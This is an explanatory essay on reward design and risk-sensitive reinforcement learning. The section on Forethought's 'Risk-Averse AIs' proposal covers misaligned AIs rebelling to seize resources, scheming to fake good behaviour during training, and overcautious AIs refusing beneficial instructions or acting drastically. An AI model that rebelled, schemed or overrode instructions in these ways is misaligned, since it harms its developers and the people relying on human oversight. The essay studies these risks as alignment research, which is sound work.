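Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep correcting the reward while the agent acts, instead of finalising it in advance. The agent could then ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer has to specify less at the start, but someone has to keep answering questions, and the agent may do something irreversible before it gets an answer.

### When full optimisation is still right

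Some errors in a reward do no harm, and limiting optimisation because of them only lowers performance. Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that rewards changes in progress without altering which policies are preferred. In the three-state example, the designer would add 5 to the reward when the agent enters the preparatory state and subtract 5 when it leaves. Staying there then brings no extra reward, the bonus cancels out over each full cycle, and the agent moves on to the goal.

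Full optimisation can be right even when the reward may well be wrong. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that maximising the likeliest reward can be optimal when returns are linear. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only job A matters to the designer and a 40% chance that only job B does. If the agent spends a share $f$ of its time on A and returns are linear, its expected worth is

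$$0.6f + 0.4(1-f),$$

which is largest at $f = 1$. The agent should spend all its time on A and earn 0.6 on average, because splitting its time equally would earn only 0.5. With diminishing returns, for instance if worth grows with the square root of time, the best choice is to spend about 69% of the time on A. That earns 0.72 on average, while working only on A still earns 0.6.

The argument holds only if one of the agent's candidate rewards is the true one and pursuing one candidate does little damage when another is true. If working full-time on A had a value of −10 to the designer whenever B was the true reward, its expected value would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. An agent that averaged over both candidates would avoid this loss, but one that considered only the most likely reward would not.

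## Training the agent itself to be averse to risk

Designers limit optimisation in the hope that an agent with a faulty reward will pursue it less hard. A newer proposal addresses the same problem but lets the agent optimise as hard as it can. The aim is to give the agent preferences modest enough that people can afford to pay it to behave.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They are concerned with misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control and seize the world's resources. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work, in money or computing time, and stopping the payments if it rebels.

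A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe will try unless it is offered more than half the universe. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

In the routing examples, the right curve came from the traveller's deadline. Here the curve describes how much the agent values its own resources. The designer, who may be indifferent to risk, chooses it so that the agent will accept small offers when bargaining. The proposal is also meant for cases where the designer has scored the wrong thing. It could limit the damage in those cases, though it doesn't correct the proxy.

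### What cooperation costs

Forethought recommends exponential utility, $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, which economists also call constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Here $w$ is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. The main example uses $\alpha = 0.01$.

Suppose the agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ if it cooperates. If a successful rebellion is worth $W$, the agent cooperates when

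$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.50\,(1 - e^{-0.01W}).$$

For a very large $W$, the last exponential is practically zero, which leaves

$$e^{-0.01x} < \frac{0.01}{0.51}, \qquad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.18.$$

An offer with a present value of $394 is therefore enough. For an agent that discounts future payments by 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The size of the prize hardly matters because utility can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995. If a successful rebellion brought in only $1,000, the payment would have to be $392.95. If it brought in the whole universe, the payment would have to be only 23 cents higher. Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but their proposal doesn't require the agent's preferences to be wise.

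In general, if the agent expects to be paid with probability $p$ and to rebel successfully with probability $q$, the payment has to exceed $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$. The table gives this threshold for $\alpha = 0.01$.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed if trust is 51% | Payment needed if trust is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $11 |
| 50% | $393 | $75 |
| 90% | no payment is enough | $294 |
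| 97% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

No deal is possible with an agent that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead for deals with earlier, weaker AIs, or with the same AI earlier in its training. These AIs would have reason to suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test. People could pay them to reveal their misalignment or to help make later AIs safe.

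A risk-averse agent might also wait to rebel until it was nearly certain to win. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argues that early, hopeless rebellions by bolder AIs could be good for humanity, because they would be clearer evidence of danger than any deal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worries about losing such warning shots. MacAskill replies that an AI could show compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, without a rebellion's damage. In LessWrong's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, another commenter replies that, on illustrative numbers, a risk-neutral AI would rebel only if its chance of success were above 1%, which is a lot of risk to accept for a warning.

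The value of paying an AI to confess depends heavily on how convincing the confession would be, since a harmless AI might also confess for money. Forethought's plan to watch what the AI buys would help, because spending its pay on paperclips is stronger evidence that an AI wants them than merely saying so.

### Too little aversion and too much

If $\alpha$ is 10,000 times smaller, the payment has to be 10,000 times larger, or about $3.94 million. This agent is almost risk-neutral about small sums, and is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. Yet it would give up a 50% chance at the universe for a wage of about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks would be a bargain for a superintelligent system's work.

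A larger $\alpha$ makes rebellion even less attractive, but too large an $\alpha$ can make the agent prefer a small, likely theft to cooperation. Suppose the agent could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The example agent would cooperate, but by the formula, an agent with an $\alpha$ above about 0.072, only seven times the example's value, would steal.

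With the same probabilities, the example agent too would steal any sum above about $70. Even an unlimited offer would raise that limit only to about $72. If the agent were 95% confident of receiving the $394 payment, the limit would be about $280. Developers who want to prevent small thefts should therefore make their promises more credible, or choose a smaller $\alpha$ and pay more. Forethought recommends that developers build a public record of keeping promises to AIs, and that they pay much more than the minimum as a margin for error.

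### Working for someone who isn't averse to risk

Forethought argues that an agent averse to risk could still manage a fund well, because it is averse to risk only with its own resources and its employer can design its pay accordingly. Hedge funds already use bonuses to encourage traders to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own.

Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ and no savings has to choose between a certain profit of $400,000 for its employer and an even chance of $1 million or nothing. A risk-neutral employer prefers the gamble. If the agent earns a flat commission of $161 per million, the certain profit pays it $64, with a utility of 0.47. The gamble has an expected utility of only 0.40, so the agent chooses the certain profit. If the employer cuts the pay for the smaller profit to $39, the utility of that payment drops to 0.32 and the agent takes the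 gamble. The new pay scale curves upwards just enough to cancel the curve in the agent's utility. This works only up to a maximum profit, because no payment can take the agent's utility to 1.

An employer can reward only work that it can judge. This is a problem for AI safety research, where a bad plan may look sound. Forethought suggests audits, debates between AIs, and bonuses that developers pay once they can evaluate the work. If the agent thinks good work would end its chance of a successful rebellion, and the other numbers stay the same, a bonus due in five years would have to be about $633.

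Risk aversion could also make an agent less helpful, because CARA gives extreme losses very large weight. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI values blue paperclips and hates red ones, with the same curve as before. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or do something drastic to eliminate that risk.

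Forethought replies that payments reduce the problem, since the agent can spend them on softening a catastrophe, but concedes that they don't remove it. It advises developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and to aim instead for an AI that follows instructions within firm limits. For such an AI, a catastrophe would be a serious breach of its instructions, so aversion to catastrophe would make it more obedient.

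### How to train and reward the trait

Developers could apply training methods that are already common, by describing the AI as risk-averse in the documents they use to shape its character or training it on cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Forethought also proposes two methods that use real payments. In one, Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between gambles such as $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The developer rewards the choice with the higher expected utility, runs the gamble and lets the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

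This is easy to reward accurately because the developer only has to calculate two expected utilities. Judging whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code is far harder. CARA also spares the developer from having to know how rich the AI thinks it is. If $X$ is the gamble on offer and $Y$ is everything else that the AI independently owns or expects, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha(X+Y)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha Y}\big].$$

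The second factor is the same for every gamble, so it can't affect the choice. By contrast, an agent with logarithmic utility would prefer $40 to a 50% chance of $100 if it had $10, but would take the gamble if it had $1 million.

The same formula gives Forethought a reason to think that a clever AI wouldn't argue itself out of CARA. Many risk-averse people who refuse a single favourable bet would accept a hundred of them, because the losses tend to average out. But an agent with CARA that refuses one such bet also refuses any number of independent copies of it.

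The second method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training. After each reward $r_t$, the developer pays the agent just enough to raise its utility by a fixed multiple $\beta$ of that reward. Without discounting, if $A_t$ is the agent's wealth after step $t$,

$$u(A_t) - u(A_{t-1}) = \beta r_t.$$

The policy with the highest expected return therefore also has the highest expected utility, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and no starting wealth, the first point earns the agent $10.54, the second $11.78 and the third $13.35. The tenth would require an infinite payment, so the developer has to cap the score or choose a smaller $\beta$.

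This method penalises an agent that is risk-neutral about money, because that agent would choose policies with lower returns. But an agent that ignored the money and cared only about its score would do perfectly, so success in training wouldn't show that the agent had learned the intended attitude. The agent also learns nothing about risk when the return can take only two values, because any agent would then maximise the chance of the higher one. Forethought suggests letting the agent bet on its own success in such tasks.

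### Why the target may be broad

An AI trained to follow instructions has to learn more or less one goal. But training for risk aversion can succeed even if the AI ends up wanting paperclips or staples, as long as the way it wants them makes it cautious with resources. A wide range of values of $\alpha$ would also work. Forethought adds that risk aversion seems quick to learn, citing an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

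Forethought hopes that risk aversion can take hold quickly, before an AI is able to fake good behaviour during training, which researchers call scheming. An AI might scheme if it has long-term goals and understands its situation. If it already wants vast resources and knows how to hide this, it gives up almost nothing by choosing $4 over a coin toss for $10, and the training may not change its real preferences.

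### Experiments with language models

Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so training has to use small gambles and rely on the resulting risk aversion carrying over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does, using hypothetical choices. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices, then had it choose between a safe "Cooperate" option and riskier alternatives at astronomical stakes. Before training, it cooperated about 2% of the time. The rate rose to around 70% after training on worked answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when they instead adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran.

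That is a large effect over a gap of 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. An agent that cooperated 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. The training used open-ended situations and excluded numerical menus like those in the main test. After training, both Gemma models cooperated about as often as they did when given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less.

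When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best character-trained Qwen versions made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the benchmark's questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of character training because they come from the best of twelve descriptions. On the Gemma models, direct training did at least as well.

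High scores may not mean that a model has learned the curve. In one test question, a model with $70,000 chooses between an option with an average gain of about $14,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything, and one with an average gain of about $679,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a $70,000 loss outweighs any possible gain, so a model can find the right answer by choosing the smaller chance of loss. Dhoot and colleagues therefore also used gambles close to the point of indifference. The larger Gemma model answered these without calculating and was too cautious every time. Such excess caution could lead an agent to prefer small, safe thefts.

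Neither experiment gave the models real money to spend. Thornley co-authored both, so the proposal still lacks an independent test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that some larger models already grow more cautious as hypothetical stakes rise, but nobody trained them towards a chosen $\alpha$.

Character training did little harm to the models' general abilities, with average scores on a broad knowledge test staying within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. Answers about seeking power changed only modestly, but all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones. An AI paid years after doing safety research could therefore require a larger payment. The $633 bonus assumes that the agent discounts the future by 10% a year, and at 50% a year it would have to be about $3,000.

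## Whether a scalar reward can express a non-linear payoff

Developers who train an AI on single gambles can reward any degree of risk aversion, because they score each choice as a whole. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent instead receives a reward at each step. This reward is scalar, meaning that it is a single number, and usually Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. If the agent learns the wrong policy for a non-linear payoff, a different scalar Markovian reward may fix the problem. If no such reward would work, the designer has to change what the agent can observe or what it maximises.

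### Why the curve can't go into each step

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a designer who prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so an ordinary agent takes it. If the designer's payoff is the square root of the return, the sure 5 is worth 2.24, while the gamble averages only 1.66.

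If the episode consists of this one choice, the designer can give the agent the square roots of the original amounts. This no longer works when rewards add up over several steps. An agent that collected 1 point five times would receive 5, while one that collected 5 points at once would receive 2.24, although both collected the same total. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying a curve to each reward from applying it to the whole return. Applying it to each reward makes sense when a single moment matters on its own, for example when the designer wants to penalise a dangerous situation. A designer who cares about the total has to apply the curve to the return.

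The right choice can also depend on the past. Suppose chance gives the agent either 0 or 100 points before it chooses between the sure 5 and the gamble. It should take the sure 5 if it has 0 points, but the gamble is slightly better if it has 100, with an expected payoff of 10.27 against 10.25. An agent that can't see its total can't tell these situations apart. Under a Markovian reward, some policy that looks only at the current state is always optimal, so no such reward can require the agent to choose differently based on a total that the state doesn't include.

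### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Let $\xi$ be an infinite sequence of states and actions, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$. Their returns are

$$G_i(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t), \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma \geq 0.5$ and, for every pair of sequences,

$$G_1(\xi) \leq G_1(\xi') \iff G_2(\xi) \leq G_2(\xi'),$$

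then there are constants $a$ and $b > 0$ such that $G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a$ for every sequence. A new reward that keeps all returns in the same order can therefore only shift and rescale them. It can't turn the return into its logarithm, its square root or its exponential utility.

A short version of the proof uses only two state-action pairs, the ones with the highest and lowest reward under $R_1$. In sequences made up of only these pairs, let $x_t$ be 1 if the better pair occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Both returns are then straight-line functions of $x = \sum_t \gamma^t x_t$. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, $x$ can take any value from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the $x_t$ are the binary digits of $x$, which ranges from 0 to 2. On these sequences, $G_2$ is therefore a straight-line function of $G_1$, and $G_1$ takes every value between its extremes. Any other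 sequence has the same $G_1$ as one of these. Since the two rewards order all sequences identically, sequences with the same $G_1$ must also have the same $G_2$, so the straight-line relation holds for every sequence.

The theorem as stated doesn't apply to a deadline, because a deadline makes many different returns equally good. But this proof uses only the fact that sequences with equal $G_1$ also have equal $G_2$, so it rules out every payoff function that isn't a straight line over the range of possible returns, including a threshold inside that range.

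Skalse and Abate leave open whether $\gamma$ has to be at least 0.5, but it can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$ and an agent has three actions, with rewards 0, 0.3 and 1. When two sequences first differ, the one with the higher reward at that step has the higher return, because its lead is at least 0.3 and all later rewards together are worth at most about 0.11 at that step. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 doesn't change the order of any two sequences, yet the new return isn't a straight-line function of the old one. This hardly matters in practice, since designers typically set $\gamma$ to 0.9 or more.

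More importantly, the theorem compares all sequences, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. The final state then identifies the whole history, so the designer can attach any payoff to that state. They set this exception aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment.

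### Two meanings of "express"

A designer may not need a reward that reproduces the payoff function. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward always exists when the task is to follow one particular policy with a fixed action for each state. The designer can assign a reward of 0 to the desired action and −1 to any other.

They prefer a stricter meaning, under which a task is a ranking of all policies and the reward has to produce the same ranking, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward therefore has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. In the earlier journey with a 35-minute deadline, a penalty per minute ranks the 27-minute train first. That train always meets the deadline, so the penalty expresses the task in the weaker sense. But an agent that hasn't discovered this train will choose the road over the 32-minute train and be late 20%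 of the time.

The weaker meaning also doesn't help a designer much unless they already know the right action in every state. But requiring a complete ranking may be too strict, since it would cover pairs of terrible policies that never need to be compared in training.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of sequences of a fixed length. Each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One such task is to cross a grid while always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Under a Markovian reward, if always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves in every square. A policy that zigzags between them must then be optimal too, although the task forbids it.

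Even a single desired policy can fail their test if another policy differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, but this is harmless because the agent behaves identically under both.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others than when they also had to be equally good, and fewer did as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these results don't indicate how often the problem affects tasks that people care about.

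Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists for a particular task. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each requirement that one policy outperform another is a linear inequality. Linear programming can then find rewards that meet all the requirements or show that none exist. The check requires a complete model of the environment, and its result may not carry over to another environment. They prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

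Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. On this view, whether a reward can express a task depends on how one connects rewards to preferences, and Abel and Ho think researchers have explored only a few of the possible connections.

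### What a larger state changes

State augmentation adds the running total to the state and gives a reward of $u(G)$ at the end. This gives the agent exactly the non-linear payoff that Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out. The two results are compatible because the theorem compares rewards on the same set of states. The theorem still holds on the enlarged set, but most of the sequences it covers there cannot occur, such as one in which the total jumps from 5 to 90 without any reward.

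Like the tree, the enlarged state includes the part of the history that matters. But Skalse and Abate's objections to the tree don't apply to it, because the designer needs only a payoff function and a count of the points, and the construction works in any environment that awards the same points. When the payoff function is known and episodes end, an ordinary algorithm is enough once the state includes the agent's point total. Skalse and Abate's conclusion is therefore too strong for this case. They conclude that careful reward design is sometimes not enough and that the designer then needs a different training method.

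However, the state has to contain the right summary of the past. For CVaR, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) cites Bäuerle and Ott's proof that, for a given starting target, an agent that sees how much of the target remains can do as well as one that remembers everything. Some algorithms track the current risk level $\tau$ instead. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that these algorithms can overestimate the value of some policies and choose a suboptimal one.

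### The axioms that a reward needs

Bowling and colleagues provide a way to tell which payoffs need a larger state. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, and they prefer one policy to another if, from some time on, the histories it produces always rank at least as high. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and their own fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, hold exactly when there are a Markovian reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

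$$u(k \cdot h) = r(k) + \gamma(k)\,u(h),$$

where $k \cdot h$ is the history that begins with the step $k$ and continues with $h$. The discount may differ from step to step, but it has to lie between 0 and 1.

The fifth axiom concerns a choice between two gambles. For any distributions over histories $A$ and $B$, it requires indifference between

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(k)}(k \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(k)}{1+\gamma(k)}B \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(k)}(k \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(k)}{1+\gamma(k)}A.$$

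With $\gamma(k) = 1$, these are two coin tosses between $A$ and $B$ that differ only in which history has the extra step in front. The earlier example of a 20-minute delay shows how a deadline breaks the axiom. Suppose $A$ is a 10-minute trip, $B$ is a 32-minute trip and the deadline is 35 minutes. Delaying $A$ gives trips of 30 and 32 minutes, both on time. Delaying $B$ gives trips of 52 and 10 minutes, so the traveller is late half the time. Lowering $\gamma(k)$ widens the gap between the two tosses, so no permitted discount makes the traveller indifferent.

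Bowling and colleagues use the same axiom to explain the difficulty with a task much like the grid task. In their task, the agent has to take different actions in two states, so the value of the later action depends on the earlier one.

Exponential utility of an undiscounted total satisfies the fifth axiom if no reward is negative. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) notes that this payoff turns a sum of rewards into a product, since $e^{-\alpha(w_1 + w_2)} = e^{-\alpha w_1}e^{-\alpha w_2}$. In Bowling and colleagues' equation, a step that earns $w$ points then has

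$$r = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\alpha w}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a step worth 5 points has a reward of 0.393 and a discount of 0.607. Two such steps give 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, which is the exponential utility of 10 points. With this payoff, Skalse and Abate's sure 5 points are worth 0.393 and their gamble is worth 0.334. So a scalar Markovian reward can express this kind of risk aversion without a larger state if the discount can vary. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules this out because they hold the discount fixed.

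This works less neatly for a journey, where every minute is a negative reward and the formula gives a discount above 1. It also fails if the original rewards are discounted, because the same reward then has a different effect at different times. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that the best policy in that case may have to change over time, which makes it harder to learn.

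### Objectives that no payoff function can express

CVaR breaks the independence axiom, and a larger state can't fix that. At $\tau = 0.5$, CVaR averages the worst half of all trips. That average is 36 minutes by road and 32 by slow train, so the train is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the traveller gets a 10-minute taxi or has to use the option they chose. The worst half of all trips are then the ones without the taxi, which average 28 minutes by road and 32 by train, so the road is better.

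Like CVaR, the mean-variance criterion violates independence. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 2$, it ranks a sure 2 points above a sure 0. But it ranks a coin toss between 2 and 0 below a sure 0, because the toss has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 and so scores −1. No fixed payoff function can produce this reversal, because expected utility always satisfies independence.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar penalty in an example where the agent randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. A larger state lets the agent follow the best policy, but the criterion still isn't an expected utility, because its ranking violates independence.

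Constraints on an average fail in the same way, as an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. Suppose the average cost may not exceed 25. A policy with a return of 30 and a cost of 20 is then better than one with a return of 40 and a cost of 30, which breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether to follow the policy or do nothing, which has no cost and no return. Both average costs are halved and meet the limit, so the second policy becomes better because its return is higher.

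A designer who wants only the best policy can still find it with ordinary rewards. For CVaR, this is the search over targets $b$ described earlier, with an ordinary payoff function for each target. The mean-variance criterion allows a similar search over a number $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_c\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[G - \lambda(G-c)^2\right].$$

With the right $b$ or $c$, any policy that maximises the ordinary expected payoff on the enlarged state is also best under the risk measure. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) adds that, for a fixed target $b$, the agent never gains by choosing its actions at random.

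But the right target depends on the available options. In the example, the best target is a trip of 32 minutes when there is no taxi and 20 minutes when there is one. So the designer can't choose a curve without knowing the environment. Even a curve that leads to the best policy may rank the other policies differently from CVaR.

### What the disagreement means for a designer

If the designer knows the payoff function and the agent can keep a running total, the problem is the chosen reward and its state, and both are easy to change. If the designer wants to maximise CVaR, no single reward can rank every policy correctly, so the training procedure has to search over targets or work with the whole distribution of returns. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that working with the whole distribution can optimise some objectives that standard dynamic programming can't, even when both methods have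 the running total.

The limit on what a scalar reward can express is harder to avoid when a program learns the reward from people. Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods fit a scalar Markovian reward to the data. If people judge whole journeys by whether they meet a deadline, the fitted reward will be wrong however many judgements the program receives, unless the state includes the time left. People may also lack a complete ranking for the program to learn. Abel and colleagues note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the five axioms exclude goals that cannot be compared.

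Nobody has established how much a designer loses by using the best available Markovian reward for a task that no Markovian reward can fully express. Skalse and Abate suggest bounding this loss as future work. In the earlier two-stage journey, the loss is 10 percentage points of punctuality, and no reward can remove it unless the agent also sees the time left.

A general bound of this kind would show when enlarging the state is enough, but it would cover only fully trained agents. Skalse and Abate argue for ranking all policies because training can stop before it reaches the optimum. To test this argument, researchers could train agents on the same task with an augmented reward and with a dedicated risk-sensitive method, stop both at several points, and compare how well the unfinished policies perform on the true objective.

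## Evidence from routing, motor racing and games

An experimenter can measure the loss from training on an average by training the same agent twice, once on the average and once on the true payoff, and scoring both versions on the true payoff. Very few studies of routing, motor racing or games do this, but the existing studies do show where the two objectives lead to different decisions, and often which of the two errors causes the difference.

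### Fast routes and punctual routes

Routing should give the clearest measurements, because travel time alone decides whether someone is late. Any loss from minimising average travel time must therefore come from the shape of the payoff. But researchers mostly report how quickly their planners compute routes. Niknami and Samaranayake cite earlier work on the gain in punctuality and call the gain appreciable, but they give no figure. Farhi also did not compare routes chosen for punctuality with routes chosen for speed.

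A single figure would mean little without the time budget. Suppose travel times on two routes are normally distributed. The first route averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages 32 minutes with a standard deviation of 3. A planner that minimises average time always picks the first.

| Time available | On time by the 30-minute route | On time by the 32-minute route | Gain from choosing for punctuality |
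|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50.0% | 25.2% | none |
| 33 minutes | 61.8% | 63.1% | 1.3 points |
| 36 minutes | 72.6% | 90.9% | 18.3 points |
| 40 minutes | 84.1% | 99.6% | 15.5 points |
| 60 minutes | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

In this made-up example, the choice of objective matters a lot to a traveller who has allowed a modest margin, but hardly at all to one who is very early or already running late. Researchers could report a large or negligible gain from the same two routes, depending on the time budget they chose.

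A fair comparison also has to give both planners the same freedom to change course. If an experiment compares the fixed route with the lowest average time against a policy that changes its route based on the time left, part of the gain may come from those changes. Comparing the fixed route with the lowest average time against the fixed route most likely to arrive on time would isolate the effect of the objective. That is harder to compute, since nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the route most likely to arrive on time. Niknami and Samaranayake use the best policy's chance of arriving on time as an upper limit for any fixed route, which lets the planner discard most routes early.

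Simulated gains also depend on the usual assumption that delays on different roads are independent, which Niknami and Samaranayake call a major concern. If a trip has ten links, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, independent delays give the whole trip a standard deviation of about 6.3 minutes. If all ten links slow down together, as they might in a storm, the standard deviation is 20 minutes. Simulations with independent delays may therefore understate how uncertain real trips are. The real gain could be larger or smaller than the simulated one, though, because a storm might also slow the steadier route.

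Unlike drivers, public transport passengers must decide whether to let a bus go. Suppose a slow bus at the stop takes 30 minutes. An express takes 15 minutes, but it will arrive in 5 minutes with probability 0.7 and in 25 minutes otherwise. The express takes 26 minutes on average, including the wait, so a planner that minimises average time always waits for it. A passenger with 35 minutes left would then be late 30% of the time, although the slow bus would certainly have been on time.

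Liu and colleagues include these decisions in their planner, which has to track both the time left and how long the passenger has already waited, because the wait so far changes how soon the next bus is likely to come. They also cite surveys and numerical studies in which passengers' aversion to risk strongly affected their choice of route, even more than it does on roads. These findings suggest that average time is a poor summary of what many passengers want, but they don't measure how much passengers lose.

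### What to reward in a Formula 1 race

A Formula 1 race has about twenty cars. Each team decides when its drivers make pit stops to change tyres, and which type of tyre to fit. Soft tyres are faster but wear out sooner. The first ten finishers score 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 championship points, and the others score none. Accidents can bring out a safety car, which slows everyone down, so a driver loses less time to rivals by making a pit stop.

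Race time is the simplest objective. In *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to minimise it for a single car by choosing pit stops and how much fuel and battery energy to use on each lap. The agent finished about 5 seconds behind the mathematically optimal strategy in a race of an hour and a half. Fieni and colleagues acknowledge that a team really wants championship points, but note that points can't be defined without rivals. The simulated race also had no random events, so a strategy's race time had no spread that a nonlinear payoff could weight unevenly.

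When a driver has rivals, race time is the wrong measure of success. A driver could win a slow race and finish fifteenth in a fast one with the same time, so points can't be calculated from race time alone. A designer has to measure position, or at least the gap to other cars.

In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) added one rival. In a two-car race, the gap at the finish is the right measure, with a threshold at zero separating a win from a loss. They did not reward only the win because this made training unstable, gave the agent too little feedback, and encouraged agents to focus on obstructing each other. Instead, on every lap the agent loses reward in proportion to how far behind it is or gains reward for being ahead, and it receives a bonus for winning.

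This reward also depends on how long the agent leads, which doesn't count toward the final result. An agent that leads by 2 seconds for 56 laps and then loses by 1 second on the last gets 112 − 1 = 111. An agent that trails by 2 seconds for 56 laps and then wins by 1 second gets −111 plus the bonus for winning, so it scores higher only if the bonus is above 222. Fieni and colleagues chose a bonus roughly equal to the total reward from the gaps, so either agent could score higher in a race like this. They also noticed that agents with similar rewards could differ in how well they raced, and ranked them by Elo rating, which is used for chess players and depends on who beats whom. The best agent reached 1,970, while the next three were between 914 and 970.

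They also compared these agents with one trained only on race time. Each new agent, starting behind the race-time agent, finished faster than a copy of the race-time agent did from the same position. But the new agents could also see the rival's tyres and the gap to it, and had practised driving in the disturbed air behind another car, so the result doesn't show that race time was the wrong objective. The comparison measured race time, so it doesn't give the difference in wins.

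Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, rewarded an agent almost directly for championship points. The agent, developed with the Mercedes team, receives 100 times its points at the end of the race, plus 1 for each ordinary lap and minus 10 for each unnecessary pit stop. It controlled a car whose pace gave it an expected finish between fifth and sixth in the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix. Over 1,920 simulated races, its average finishing position was 5.33, compared with 5.63 for strategies fixed in advance and 5.86 for Mercedes's own model.

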